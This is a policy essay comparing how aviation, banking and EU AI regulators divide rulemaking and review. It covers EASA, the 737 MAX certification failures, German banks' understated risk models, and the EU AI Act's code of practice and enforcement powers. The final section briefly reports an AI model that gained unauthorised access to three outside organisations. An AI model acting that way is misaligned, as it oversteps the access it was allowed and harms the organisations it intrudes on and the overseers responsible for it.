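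The finished rule is considerably stricter than the arrangements most AI developers have chosen for themselves. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/201* (2022) makes one named manager accountable for the design management system and requires the company to report a possible unsafe condition within 72 hours of identifying it. An employee who is independent of the work being checked must also examine "compliance with and adequacy of the design management system", so the company does both the compliance audit and the adequacy review itself.

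EASA then inspects the company over a cycle of up to 24 months, sometimes without warning. It can extend the cycle to 36 months for a company with a good record, and to 48 if the company also reports continuously on its own performance. A design company must get EASA's approval before making any significant change to its management system, whereas Anthropic needs only its own board's approval to change its framework.

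The European Commission explicitly based this regulation on EASA's opinion, which shows that a political body can adopt technical law without losing the drafter's expertise. But this was an easy case, because the international standard had already settled the main question and the Commission had little reason to overrule the engineers. An AI rule that forced a developer to stop training its most profitable model would be a much harder test of the arrangement. The Commission must coordinate with EASA, so it would hear the experts' objections, but EASA has no explicit veto.

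### Why the agency doesn't adopt the rules itself

The EU divided the work this way partly because a 1958 judgment, *Meroni*, limits the powers that EU institutions can give to other bodies. The High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the Commission, had let two bodies in Brussels run a scheme that subsidised scrap metal by charging steel companies. Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, challenged the charge.

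The court held that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers if a court can check their use against objective criteria. The institution may not delegate a wide discretion that lets the recipient make economic policy, because this replaces the institution's choices with the recipient's. The court called this "an actual transfer of responsibility" (quoted in Patrin, 2021, *Meroni Behind the Scenes*). According to Patrin, the judgment has governed delegation in the EU for more than sixty years and remains one of the EU's most controversial.

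Aviation rules involve the kind of choice that worried the court. A stricter rule might prevent a few deaths but ground older aircraft and raise fares, and someone has to decide whether this is worthwhile. Under *Meroni*, the Commission can rely on EASA's advice but can't delegate that decision to the agency.

The court relaxed the doctrine in 2014. Two years earlier, the EU had given its financial markets agency, ESMA, the power to restrict short selling, in which traders sell shares they don't own in the hope of buying them back more cheaply. Britain argued that this gave ESMA too much political discretion. An adviser to the court, Advocate General Jääskinen, recommended annulling the power in the *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-270/12* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2013), though on the ground that it went beyond harmonising the EU's internal market. He saw a need to balance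 the usefulness of independent agencies against the danger that they become "uncontrollable centres of arbitrary power", according to European Law Blog's *The legal limits to 'agencification' in the EU* (2014).

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-270/12* (2014) upheld ESMA's power because the law confined it tightly. ESMA could act only against a cross-border threat to financial markets or stability, and only if national authorities had failed to deal with it adequately. It had to consult other bodies and review each measure at least every three months. The Commission could also define the relevant threats in more detail. The judgment found these powers precise enough for a court to review and confirmed that agencies may adopt measures of general application.

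An EU agency can therefore have some binding powers, but probably not open-ended power to decide how safe an industry should be. The doctrine limits only the EU's institutions, so it isn't an argument against giving a national regulator wider powers. It helps explain why the Commission adopts the detailed rules in EU aviation law, as it does under the EU AI Act.

EASA still makes some important choices despite *Meroni*. Its specifications for large aeroplanes require that any failure that would destroy the aircraft be "extremely improbable". The accompanying non-binding means of compliance defines this as a probability of about one in a billion per hour of flight.

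Engineers derived the figure from past accidents. Large aircraft had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of onboard systems caused roughly a tenth of these, or one per 10 million hours. The engineers assumed that about 100 different failures could destroy an aircraft. Dividing the risk equally among them gives one per billion flight hours for each failure.

No elected body chose this number, just as no British minister chose HSE's one-in-a-million figure. It has caused much less argument, perhaps because aviation's risks fall mainly on people who decide to fly, and airlines soon lose customers if their planes crash. AI developers could impose a catastrophic risk on people who never use their products, so an expert body that picked a figure for them would have a weaker claim to public consent.

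### Manufacturers' employees who act for the government

In the United States, Congress allows the FAA to appoint private people to examine aircraft and issue certificates on its behalf. The practice is almost as old as American aviation law. Since 2009, Boeing has had an Organization Designation Authorization, which permits a unit inside the company to check whether Boeing's designs meet the FAA's rules. Boeing pays the unit's members, but they act for the government when they approve a design. At the time of the 737 MAX accidents, the unit had about 1,500 members, and the FAA office supervising it had about 45 staff.

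European regulators rely on manufacturers too. A European design company verifies its own compliance and can approve minor changes without asking EASA. EU Monitor describes a 2019 regulation under which EASA uses risk criteria to choose which of a company's demonstrations to verify. But the company's engineers act for their employer when they declare that a design complies, and EASA still decides separately, whereas in the American system a company employee may also make the government's decision.

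### What happened with the 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. The software relied on a single sensor to measure the plane's angle. In October 2018, a faulty reading caused MCAS to push down the nose of a Lion Air flight repeatedly until the pilots lost control. The same thing happened to an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

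Boeing could rely on a single sensor because of how it classified the danger. The permitted probability of a failure depends on how severe its effects would be. Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", a category that allows about one failure in 100,000 flight hours, compared with one in a billion for the catastrophic category. The rating assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds. In a Boeing simulator test in 2012, a pilot took more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic.

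Boeing also changed MCAS during development. The original version worked only at high speed and could move the tail by 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016, Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees. The Department of Transportation's inspector general later found that FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided on pilot training did not. A panel of aviation authorities from several countries found that Boeing's documents never described MCAS to the FAA as one complete function that the agency could assess.

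The most critical investigation came from Congress. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the House Transportation Committee's final report, described several cases in which Boeing employees authorised to represent the FAA failed to tell it about safety problems. Some had raised their concerns only inside the company. Several knew about the ten-second simulator result. The committee attributed the crashes partly to "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" (quoted in the committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report*, 2020). Democratic staff wrote the report (WHYY, *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures for deadly 737 Max plane*), but the inspector general and the international panel independently found gaps in what the FAA knew.

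These findings suggest that a reviewer who relies on the reviewed company can miss design changes. The FAA's specialists expected a system that made small adjustments at high speed, while Boeing was building a much more powerful one. But delegation doesn't explain everything that went wrong.

The FAA had kept the decision on pilot training for itself, but there too it failed to keep track of MCAS. In a 2021 settlement with the Department of Justice, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training about how the software was used at low speed. More government reviewers might have asked better questions, but a company can mislead them too. A second regulator also adds little protection if it mostly trusts the first, and EASA had relied heavily on the FAA's work when it approved the MAX before the crashes.

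Some of the failures happened inside the government. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020) highlights the finding that FAA managers overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing". In one case, FAA specialists wanted better protection for the MAX's rudder cables against debris from an exploding engine, but managers accepted Boeing's design. Ending delegation would not have helped those specialists, because they lacked the authority to act on information they already had.

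### The 2020 reform and Boeing's authority since

Congress kept delegation but put more conditions on it. The House Transportation Committee considered a bipartisan bill in September 2020 (*Opening Statements from Chairs DeFazio and Larsen During Full T&I Committee Markup*, 2020), and Congress passed the final version, the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, that December.

The FAA must now approve each member of a manufacturer's unit individually and give them FAA advisers they can contact directly. The act makes it illegal for company managers to interfere with a member's work for the government. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of any system that can move the flight controls without a command from the pilot. Before the FAA delegates a decision on a critical design feature, it must examine the manufacturer's assumptions about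 how pilots will respond. If this last requirement had applied to MCAS, the FAA would have had to examine the basis for Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds.

The act also created an expert panel to examine how the units were working. In its February 2024 report, the panel found that Boeing had reorganised its unit to make interference less likely, but that the company could still punish members through their pay or the order of layoffs. A law can prohibit pressure on a reviewer, but the pressure is hard to remove when the company under review sets the reviewer's pay. The private assessors that some American AI bills propose would face less of this pressure because they would not be the developer's employees, though a developer that chose and paid its assessor could still exert some.

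A month before the panel reported, a plug covering an unused door opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight, because workers at Boeing's factory had not put back the bolts that held it. Nobody died. The 2020 reforms had focused on design approval, but this accident came from a mistake in building one aircraft. The FAA responded by limiting how many MAX aircraft Boeing could make each month and sending more inspectors to its factories.

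Even so, delegation has expanded again. In May 2025, the FAA renewed Boeing's authorisation for three years, until 2028, unless the agency withdraws it sooner. In September 2025, it let Boeing resume issuing some airworthiness certificates, the documents that clear an individual aircraft to fly. The FAA had taken this task away for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. Boeing and the FAA began issuing the certificates in alternate weeks, which lets the agency compare the company's work with its own. The FAA argued that sharing the work would free its inspectors to watch production more closely.

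### The case for delegation

The FAA's main defence is that it could not do the work alone. In March 2019, its acting head, Daniel Elwell, told senators that taking all certification in-house would require about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion. The FAA had an interest in a high estimate, and it could take back the most dangerous decisions without taking back all of them. But even hiring far fewer people would be difficult for an agency that competes with manufacturers for the same engineers. Hiring would be harder still for AI regulators, because developers pay their best researchers far more than any government does.

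Reviewers' expertise matters as much as how many of them there are. The engineers who designed a flight-control system understand it better than an official who sees it for a few weeks, and some of the most important warnings about MCAS came from inside Boeing. Companies also make thousands of small changes to a design, and an agency that checked each one itself would have less time for the few that could cause a crash.

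The safety record also gives delegation some support. Between February 2009 and January 2025, no American passenger airline had an accident that killed more than one person, and manufacturers' employees did much of the certification work during that time. Better engines, training and air traffic control also contributed, so delegation explains at most part of the record. Still, the record is hard to reconcile with the claim that company employees can't be trusted with any of this work.

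Routine checks seem the safest to delegate, because an official can repeat a sample of them and catch a careless company. The safety of the 737 MAX depended on a harder judgement about whether a fault in new software was "major" or could destroy the aircraft. The FAA could not tell which decisions it needed to review itself unless it knew about the change that made the software more powerful, and it relied on Boeing for that information.

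## Banking: one regulator writes the rules and approves firms' own risk models

In British banking, one regulator, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), writes the detailed rules, judges each bank's estimates of its own risks and punishes banks that break the rules. The PRA is part of the Bank of England. Parliament sets its objectives, and the Treasury, Britain's finance ministry, decides which activities it regulates. A bank that is unsure what a rule requires can ask the PRA, which wrote it. But the record of banks' own risk models, especially in Germany, suggests that a supervisor with strong powers can approve estimates for years without noticing that they are optimistic.

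### What Parliament and the Treasury control

The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 gives the PRA the general objective of promoting the safety and soundness of the firms it supervises. Unlike the Health and Safety Executive, the PRA makes binding rules itself and doesn't usually need a minister to sign them.

The PRA gained much of this power only recently. While Britain belonged to the EU, EU regulations set most bank capital requirements. Britain kept them as domestic law when it left, so even a technical change could require legislation. The *Financial Services and Markets Act 2023* (2023) revokes this inherited law in stages, at times the Treasury chooses, and the regulators write replacement rules. What remains of the main EU capital regulation moves into the PRA's rulebook on 1 January 2027, according to A&O Shearman's *UK PRA final policy on restatement of CRR requirements*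 (2026).

The PRA and the Treasury still have to coordinate. In July 2026, the PRA published final rules that depended on regulations the Treasury had not yet made. Regulation Tomorrow's *PRA publishes policy statement in relation to overseas prudential requirements regime* (2026) reports that the Treasury agreed to this, and that the PRA will amend or revoke its rules if the regulations change or are never made.

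In exchange for the wider powers, Parliament added several checks:

- The PRA has a secondary objective to support economic growth and international competitiveness, and PRA's *Competitiveness and growth* is a report to Parliament on its progress.
- It must estimate the costs and benefits of its rules where it reasonably can. It must also consult a panel on these estimates before it consults the public, as PRA's *The Prudential Regulation Authority's approach to cost benefit analysis* (2024) explains. The panel's members come from outside the PRA.
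- The Treasury can name matters that the regulators must take into account, a power listed in the *Explanatory Notes to the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023*. It can also oblige them to make rules on a particular subject.

The government considered letting ministers override individual rules but dropped the idea in November 2022. The Treasury can therefore tell the PRA what to consider when making rules, but it has no general power to rewrite them.

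### How a lower estimate cuts required capital

A bank's capital is roughly the money its shareholders can lose before depositors and other lenders lose anything. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and regulators from around the world, agrees on standards for how much capital banks should have. These standards have no legal force until national authorities put them into law.

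Under the first Basel agreement, from 1988, a bank needed capital worth 8% of its risk-weighted assets. To calculate these, it multiplied each loan or other asset by a fixed weight for its type. An ordinary company loan had a weight of 100%, so €100 million of such loans required €8 million of capital. Because the weight was the same for weak and strong companies, banks had a reason to prefer lending to weak ones, which paid more interest.

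The second agreement, which Germany applied from 2007, let banks estimate the risk of each loan themselves. The most important estimate is the probability that the borrower will default within a year. The bank enters this probability into the Basel Committee's formula, which calculates a loss that the bank would expect to exceed in only one year in 1,000. The regulators chose that threshold, so here too an expert body set the level of acceptable risk.

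The table applies the formula to €100 million of company loans. It uses the second agreement's standard assumptions that the loans last two and a half years and that the bank loses 45% of any loan that defaults. It leaves out the agreement's small scaling factor.

| Step | Bank estimates a 1% chance of default | Bank estimates a 0.5% chance of default |
|---|---|---|
| Share of loans that default in the very bad year | 14.0% | 9.8% |
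| Loss in that year | €6.3 million | €4.4 million |
| Minus the loss in an average year | €0.45 million | €0.23 million |
| Multiplier for the length of the loans | 1.26 | 1.33 |
| Required capital | €7.4 million | €5.6 million |

Halving the estimate reduces the required capital by €1.8 million, or about a quarter. The bank can use the difference to support more lending or pay it out to shareholders, so a cautious estimate costs it money.

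For this reason, a bank needs the regulator's permission before it can use its own models to set its capital. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) describes the process in Germany, where a bank had to show that it had used a model internally for at least three years and that the model measured risk well. Supervisors examined the model and could delay approval until they were satisfied. After approval, the bank had to validate the model every year and adjust it if its estimates didn't match actual defaults. This is an adequacy review with legal force, and it is stricter than any outside review that Anthropic's safety framework requires.

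### Thirty-two banks and the same borrowers

The Basel Committee's *Analysis of risk-weighted assets for credit risk in the banking book* (2013) compared how 32 large banks from 13 jurisdictions assessed the same governments, banks and companies. The banks mostly agreed on which borrowers were riskier, but disagreed about how risky each one was. Suppose every bank had reported a capital ratio (capital as a share of risk-weighted assets) of 10%. If they had all used the median risk weight for each borrower instead, 22 would have stayed within one percentage point of 10%, but one would have fallen to 7.8% and another would have risen to 11.8%.

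A bank far from the median was not necessarily wrong, because nobody knew the true risk. Using a larger set of banks, the Committee also calculated that up to three quarters of the variation in average risk weights came from differences in what the banks owned.

The disagreement was greatest over governments, which seldom default. For many governments, the middle half of the banks' estimates of their losses in a default spanned 25 to 35 percentage points. When Committee members visited some of the banks with unusual results, a common explanation was that the bank had too little data on rare defaults and had used expert judgement to adjust its estimates. AI developers have even less data on catastrophes, so their risk assessments would probably vary more.

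### German banks' two sets of estimates

The Basel comparison showed inconsistency but not whether banks were understating their risks to hold less capital. Behn and colleagues could test this because German supervisors approved models for one group of loans at a time. Of the 1,603 banks in their data, 45 chose to use their own models. For several years, each of these banks had some loans under approved models and others still under the fixed weights. The bank reported default estimates for both, but only the estimates from approved models affected its required capital.

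Behn and colleagues looked for companies that had borrowed from two of these banks, one where the estimate affected capital and one where it didn't. Both banks were estimating the same thing, the chance that this company would default within a year. The estimates that affected capital were 22% to 29% lower. The averages for all the loans, from 2008 to 2012, follow the same pattern:

| | Estimate affected capital | Estimate did not affect capital |
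|---|---|---|
| Average estimated chance of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate, lowest to highest year | 2.1% to 3.0% | 1.9% to 2.6% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

Banks charged more interest on the loans they reported as safer, which suggests they knew about the extra risk. The interest figures are less certain than the others, because Behn and colleagues had to infer them from repayments and company accounts for a smaller sample.

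Among the loans that banks rated safest, the average estimated default rate was 0.06%, but 0.53% of the loans defaulted. Banks needed €1.9 of capital for every €100 of unsecured lending in this group, but would have needed €6.1 based on the actual default rate. Across all loans under approved models, Behn and colleagues put the shortfall at roughly €34.7 billion, or 76% of the capital that the rules required for the unsecured part. Banks with less capital to spare also tended to have lower estimates for the same company.

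The supervisors missed this partly because they examined hundreds of models one by one, and a single model covers too few defaults to prove a bias quickly. They also didn't see the interest rates. The bias was larger in loans that banks made after the new rules began. Banks didn't suddenly lower their estimates for old loans when supervisors approved a model, a change that might have attracted attention.

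Behn and colleagues don't accuse the banks of fraud, and they consider an innocent explanation. The bank whose model is most optimistic about a company will be the most eager to lend to it, so the loans banks make will tend to have risk estimates that are too low. This may account for some of the bias, but it doesn't explain why the same banks charged higher interest. Behn and colleagues also doubt that supplying supervisors' own models would have solved the problem, because banks would have adapted to those too. They didn't test this, and a model the bank can't adjust should at least remove some of its opportunities to understate risk. They also didn't weigh the lost safety against the reform's benefits, such as the 45 banks' lending growing by roughly 9% relative to others.

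### A floor under the models

In December 2017, the Basel Committee agreed to limit how much a bank could lower its capital requirement by using its own models. Under this "output floor", a bank's risk-weighted assets can't be less than 72.5% of what the standard method would give. Suppose a bank has €100 billion of risk-weighted assets by the standard method but only €60 billion by its own models. The floor raises the €60 billion to €72.5 billion, so the bank's minimum capital at 8% rises from €4.8 billion to €5.8 billion.

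The floor works even if supervisors can't find the error in a model. But it treats a bank with unusually safe loans the same as one with unusually optimistic estimates. A bank whose models give €90 billion could also lower its estimates to €72.5 billion before the floor had any effect.

The EU has applied the floor since January 2025. It started at 50% and rises in steps to 72.5% in 2030, with temporary relief for some loans until the end of 2032. In Britain, the PRA's final rules start on 1 January 2027, and the floor also reaches its full level in 2030, according to PillarIQ's *Basel 3.1*, a vendor's guide for banks. The PRA's *Implementation of Basel 3.1* (2026) justifies the reform partly by what the Basel Committee called a "worrying degree of variability" in banks' risk weights. In January 2025, the PRA had postponed the start by a year, citing uncertainty about American plans and the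 effect on British competitiveness. Its new secondary objective had evidently begun to affect the timing of its safety rules.

The United States has not adopted the international floor. According to Holland & Knight's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose New Rules To Reduce Regulatory Capital Requirements*, the largest American banks currently calculate their capital requirements using both the standard method and their own models, and must meet the stricter result. This works much like a 100% floor. In 2023, regulators proposed rules with a 72.5% floor, according to Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026).

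The 2023 proposal would have raised capital requirements at some banks by as much as 20%, and the industry campaigned against it until after the presidential election. In March 2026, under a new head of supervision appointed by President Trump, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies proposed rules that would cut capital requirements at the biggest banks by 4.8%. Michael Barr, the previous head of supervision, called the changes "unnecessary and unwise" (Schroeder, 2026, *US regulators soften bank capital rules, freeing billions for lending and buybacks*).

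Even so, the new proposal is tougher than the international standard on one point. Mondaq's *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework* notes that the proposal would stop banks from using their own risk models for loans and for operational failures such as fraud. Banks could still use them for trading risks, with no output floor. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026) reported on 1 December that the Federal Reserve was preparing to finalise the rules.

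The long delay has little to do with how countries divide the tasks. EU legislators adopted the floor in a statute, while British and American regulators write the rules themselves. Yet Britain is starting two years after the EU, and the United States may never adopt the floor. A regulator that writes its own rules can act without a legislature, but it can also change course when it gets new leadership or a new objective.

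### Wells Fargo's living will

Large American banks must also write a resolution plan, or "living will", which explains how the bank could go through bankruptcy without a government bailout or wider panic. Congress required these plans in 2010, after the financial crisis. The Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, review them. If both find that a plan is not credible, the bank must fix it. If the bank doesn't, they can jointly raise its capital requirements or restrict its growth and activities, and after two more years they can order it to sell parts of its business.

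A living will resembles an AI developer's safety framework more closely than a capital model does, because it is mostly a written argument about what the company would do in an emergency. The reviewers also began with a vague standard, since the statute didn't define a "credible" plan. The biggest banks filed their first plans in 2012. In August 2014, the FDIC judged 11 plans not credible. The Federal Reserve criticised the plans too but did not make the same formal finding, so the banks faced no penalties. It took until April 2016 for the two agencies to jointly reject five banks' plans, specify the deficiencies and publish more detailed guidance.

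Four of the five banks corrected their plans by the October deadline. The fifth, Wells Fargo, had still not adequately explained how its subsidiaries would keep shared services running during a bankruptcy or how it would simplify its legal structure. In December 2016, the agencies barred it from setting up new international banking entities and from buying any non-bank company. They also threatened to cap the size of some of its businesses if it failed again. Wells Fargo submitted another revision by the end of March 2017, and the agencies lifted the restrictions in April.

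The penalty got the bank to produce an acceptable plan within four months, but that plan might not have worked in a crisis. When Credit Suisse collapsed in March 2023, the Swiss authorities had a resolution plan available but arranged a takeover by UBS instead. Reviewers can make a company answer their objections, but a real emergency may involve choices that neither side planned for.

### Judging AI risks without a record of losses

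Bank supervisors can compare predictions with results. Tens of thousands of German loans came under approved models each year, and 2% to 3% of them defaulted, so a biased estimate left evidence within a few years. A regulator of frontier AI would have very little evidence of this kind. Suppose 20 developers each worked for ten years without causing a catastrophe. If the risk stayed constant, a reviewer could conclude from those 200 developer-years, with 95% confidence, only that each developer's yearly risk was below about 1.5%. The record could not support a claim that the risk is one in 10,000, which is 150 times lower. The risk is also unlikely to stay constant while models improve.

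Banks also measure their losses in money, so they can add up the risks of different loans and hold capital against the total. AI developers have no common unit for adding up the risks of their models. A model's score on a test of biological knowledge doesn't convert into a probability that somebody will make a pathogen, and holding capital can't make up for mass deaths.

The German evidence is still relevant to AI because it concerns incentives more than data. Banks gave lower estimates when lower estimates saved them money. A law that attached expensive duties to a capability threshold would give developers that assess their own models a stronger reason to conclude that the models fall below it. German supervisors had more data than an AI regulator is likely to have and could withhold approval, but they still missed the bias.

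Some of the methods in banking don't need a record of losses. A regulator could ask several expert teams to assess the same AI model independently, much as the Basel Committee asked banks to assess the same borrowers. If the teams reached very different conclusions, the regulator would know not to rely on any one of them, though it still wouldn't know the true risk. Bank supervisors also examine the whole company, as advocates of "entity-based" regulation want for AI developers. This could help a reviewer find evidence like the German interest rates. For example, if a developer told the regulator that a model was harmless but restricted its own staff's access to it, the reviewer could ask why.

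The output floor is harder to copy because it depends on the standard weights, which regulators had used for decades before they needed them to check banks' models. AI has no agreed standard measure of risk, so a legislature can't require developers to assume at least 72.5% of it. It could instead require a fixed minimum of protection, such as a set level of security for every model trained with more than a given amount of computing power, regardless of the developer's own assessment. Somebody would have to choose the security level and the computing threshold, with less data than the Basel Committee had.

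## The EU AI Act: the Commission adopts the rules and its AI Office reviews the frameworks

The European Commission is the main regulator of frontier AI in the EU. It decides which models the EU AI Act's strictest duties cover, judges whether the industry's code of practice is good enough, and fines developers that break the law. Its AI Office, which is part of the Commission and not a separate agency like EASA, reviews developers' safety frameworks. Developers therefore deal with a single authority, but they can't find out in advance how much risk it will accept, because neither the Act nor the code sets a level.

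### The duties and the threshold

The European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments vote, passed the AI Act in 2024. The Act's strictest duties for AI models apply to models with "systemic risk". The European Commission describes this as a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models of the day, or from others with an equivalent impact. The Commission's examples, listed in Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), include biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

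Article 55 of the Act requires a developer to test its model with state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attacks on the model's defences. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and cyberattack. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) quotes the duty on systemic risks, which covers risks from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of a model. Article 55 doesn't specify how far the developer must reduce these risks.

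The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. A common rule of thumb for estimating this number is to multiply the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) by the word fragments in its training data, then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion fragments would need 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the threshold. With 20 trillion fragments, it would need 1.2 × 10²⁵ and fall under the stricter duties. The developer can argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, and the Commission decides. The Commission can also add a model below the threshold to the category.

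A fixed threshold catches more models as computing gets cheaper, so the Commission can change it through delegated rules. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, lets either body block such a change within three months, or six if one of them asks for more time. Either can also revoke the Commission's power to make these changes. The Commission can use this power to change which developers have duties under Article 55, but changing the duties themselves would take a new vote on the Act.

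### A code of practice by outside experts

Article 55 is so general that most of the detail is in a voluntary code of practice. The AI Office organises the drafting under *Article 56* and can invite developers and national authorities to take part, with support from academics and civil society. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the work. In the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote the chapter on safety and security, which concerns only developers of the most advanced models.

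The code took about nine months to write, far less than the 41 months EASA needed for its opinion on safety management systems. It came out on 10 July 2025, nearly ten weeks after the Act's deadline and 23 days before the duties began. On 1 August, the day before the duties began, the Commission issued its opinion that the code "adequately covers" the developers' obligations, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* reports that the AI Board, where the member states have seats, endorsed the code the same day. The Commission could not enforce the duties until August 2026, so developers had another year to adapt.

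Until July 2026 the Commission could also have approved a code through an implementing act, a binding measure that needs the support of a committee of national officials. Approval would have given the code "general validity" across the EU. The European Parliament and Council removed this option, reasoning that codes have limited legal effect and don't need such a formal step. The Commission now publishes its own assessment after taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion. The change simplified the process but removed the member states' possible vote on a code, leaving them with an advisory role.

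If the AI Office finds the code inadequate, the Commission may use a stronger power and impose common rules for all developers by implementing act. National officials do vote on such an act. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* traces how European lawmakers came to accept voluntary codes partly by putting a legal backstop behind them. This backstop is hard to use, though, because the Commission would first have to conclude that a code it had endorsed was inadequate. A developer's refusal to sign a good code doesn't trigger it, and neither does poor compliance by signatories.

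### What a signatory sends to the AI Office

A developer that signs the safety and security chapter must write a framework much like the ones companies already had. In it, the developer divides each risk into tiers, usually by what a model can do, explains which protections it will add at each tier, and estimates when it will reach the next tier. The developer also writes its own criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, and promises to go ahead with a model only if the model meets them.

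For each model, the developer also writes a Model Report, which applies the framework to that model. It contains the test results, the protections and the argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The developer must normally also have independent outside evaluators test the model. The developer can skip this step if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and found none.

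| Document | When the AI Office receives it |
|---|---|
| Notice that a model has reached the computing threshold | Within two weeks of the developer reaching it or learning that it will |
| Safety framework | Within five working days of the developer adopting it, which must happen at least two weeks before release |
| Model Report | By the day of release, or up to 15 working days later if the Office accepts that the developer is acting in good faith and the developer sends an interim report |
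| Updated framework or Model Report | Within five working days of the developer confirming the update |
| First report on a serious incident | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

The first deadline comes from the Act, and the others come from the code. A developer must update its Model Report whenever it has good reason to think its safety argument no longer holds. For its most capable models, it must send an update at least every six months, with a few exceptions.

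The developer must also reassess its framework at least every 12 months, as BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* notes, or sooner if a serious incident casts doubt on it. The developer itself carries out both parts of the reassessment, a compliance audit and an adequacy review.

The AI Office sees more than most outsiders, because signatories must send it their frameworks and Model Reports without redactions unless national security law requires them. But it may first see a Model Report on the day the model goes on sale. The developer can sell the model while the AI Office is still reading the report, whereas a British oil company must wait for its regulator to finish its review before operating a new platform.

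### If the AI Office disagrees

The code has no procedure for rejecting a framework. If the AI Office thinks a developer has set its risk tiers too high, it can raise the matter informally, but it can force a change only through the Act. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had four main powers over developers of general-purpose models, which it uses through the AI Office.

The first step is usually a request for information under Article 91. If the answers are insufficient, or the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model under Article 92 after consulting the Board. The Commission may appoint outside experts for this. The Commission set out the procedure in a regulation it adopted on 20 July 2026, according to Sorainen's *European Legal Update* (2026). The law firm CMS wrote that the draft would have let the Commission ask for a model's source code and weights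 and for access to the computers that run it. CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association for technology companies, told the Commission in April that the draft needed "significant improvements". Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* summarises the final version, which gives a developer the right to see its case file and to answer the preliminary findings before the Commission fines it.

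Article 93 lets the Commission request changes, restrict a model's sale in the EU or recall it. The Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer, and the Commission can make any promises the developer makes there legally binding. But according to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission can ask a developer to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation of the model has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". An official who finds a framework weak therefore can't simply order the company to rewrite it. The Office would have to evaluate the model first, which takes skilled staff and time.

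The Commission can also fine a developer for breaching Article 55 or ignoring a request, up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum is €600 million, or about 11 days of sales. A developer might gain more than that by releasing a model a month before its rivals. Losing access to the European market would be a much stronger deterrent.

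### Developers that don't sign

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the whole code (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Elon Musk's AI company signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign any of it.

Meta has the same duties under Article 55 as the others. It must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance", but there is no standard form for doing so and no deadline for an answer. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission suggested that companies that have not signed the code compare their own measures with the code's and explain the gaps, and warned that they might receive more requests for information. The code therefore influences even a company that rejected it, because it is the benchmark the reviewer knows best.

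Signing can also help a developer that is fined, because the Act tells the Commission to take the developer's commitments under the code into account when it sets the fine. But signing doesn't guarantee that the developer has complied. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council wrote in the preamble to their amendments that the codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity". Such a presumption would oblige the Commission to treat a signatory that keeps to the code as compliant unless it could prove otherwise, and the Act reserves it for formal European standards. *Regulating AI Agents*, a March 2026 article by legal scholars, had said that adherence to the code does give this presumption, and developers could make the same mistake.

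### The first requests for information

The AI Office used its new powers within weeks of getting them. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mätzler was probably closer to the events, because his firm represents AI developers in the EU.

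Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One concerned safety and security, independent testing, and how developers monitor their models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the Office. Mätzler adds that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. He says the Office was very cooperative before August, and thinks the requests show that the Office now expects companies to have their documents ready.

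Two security incidents earlier in the summer made the requests more urgent. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the Office questioned OpenAI about the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic about a model that gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The Office had found the companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, announced the requests at a summit in Dublin in October.

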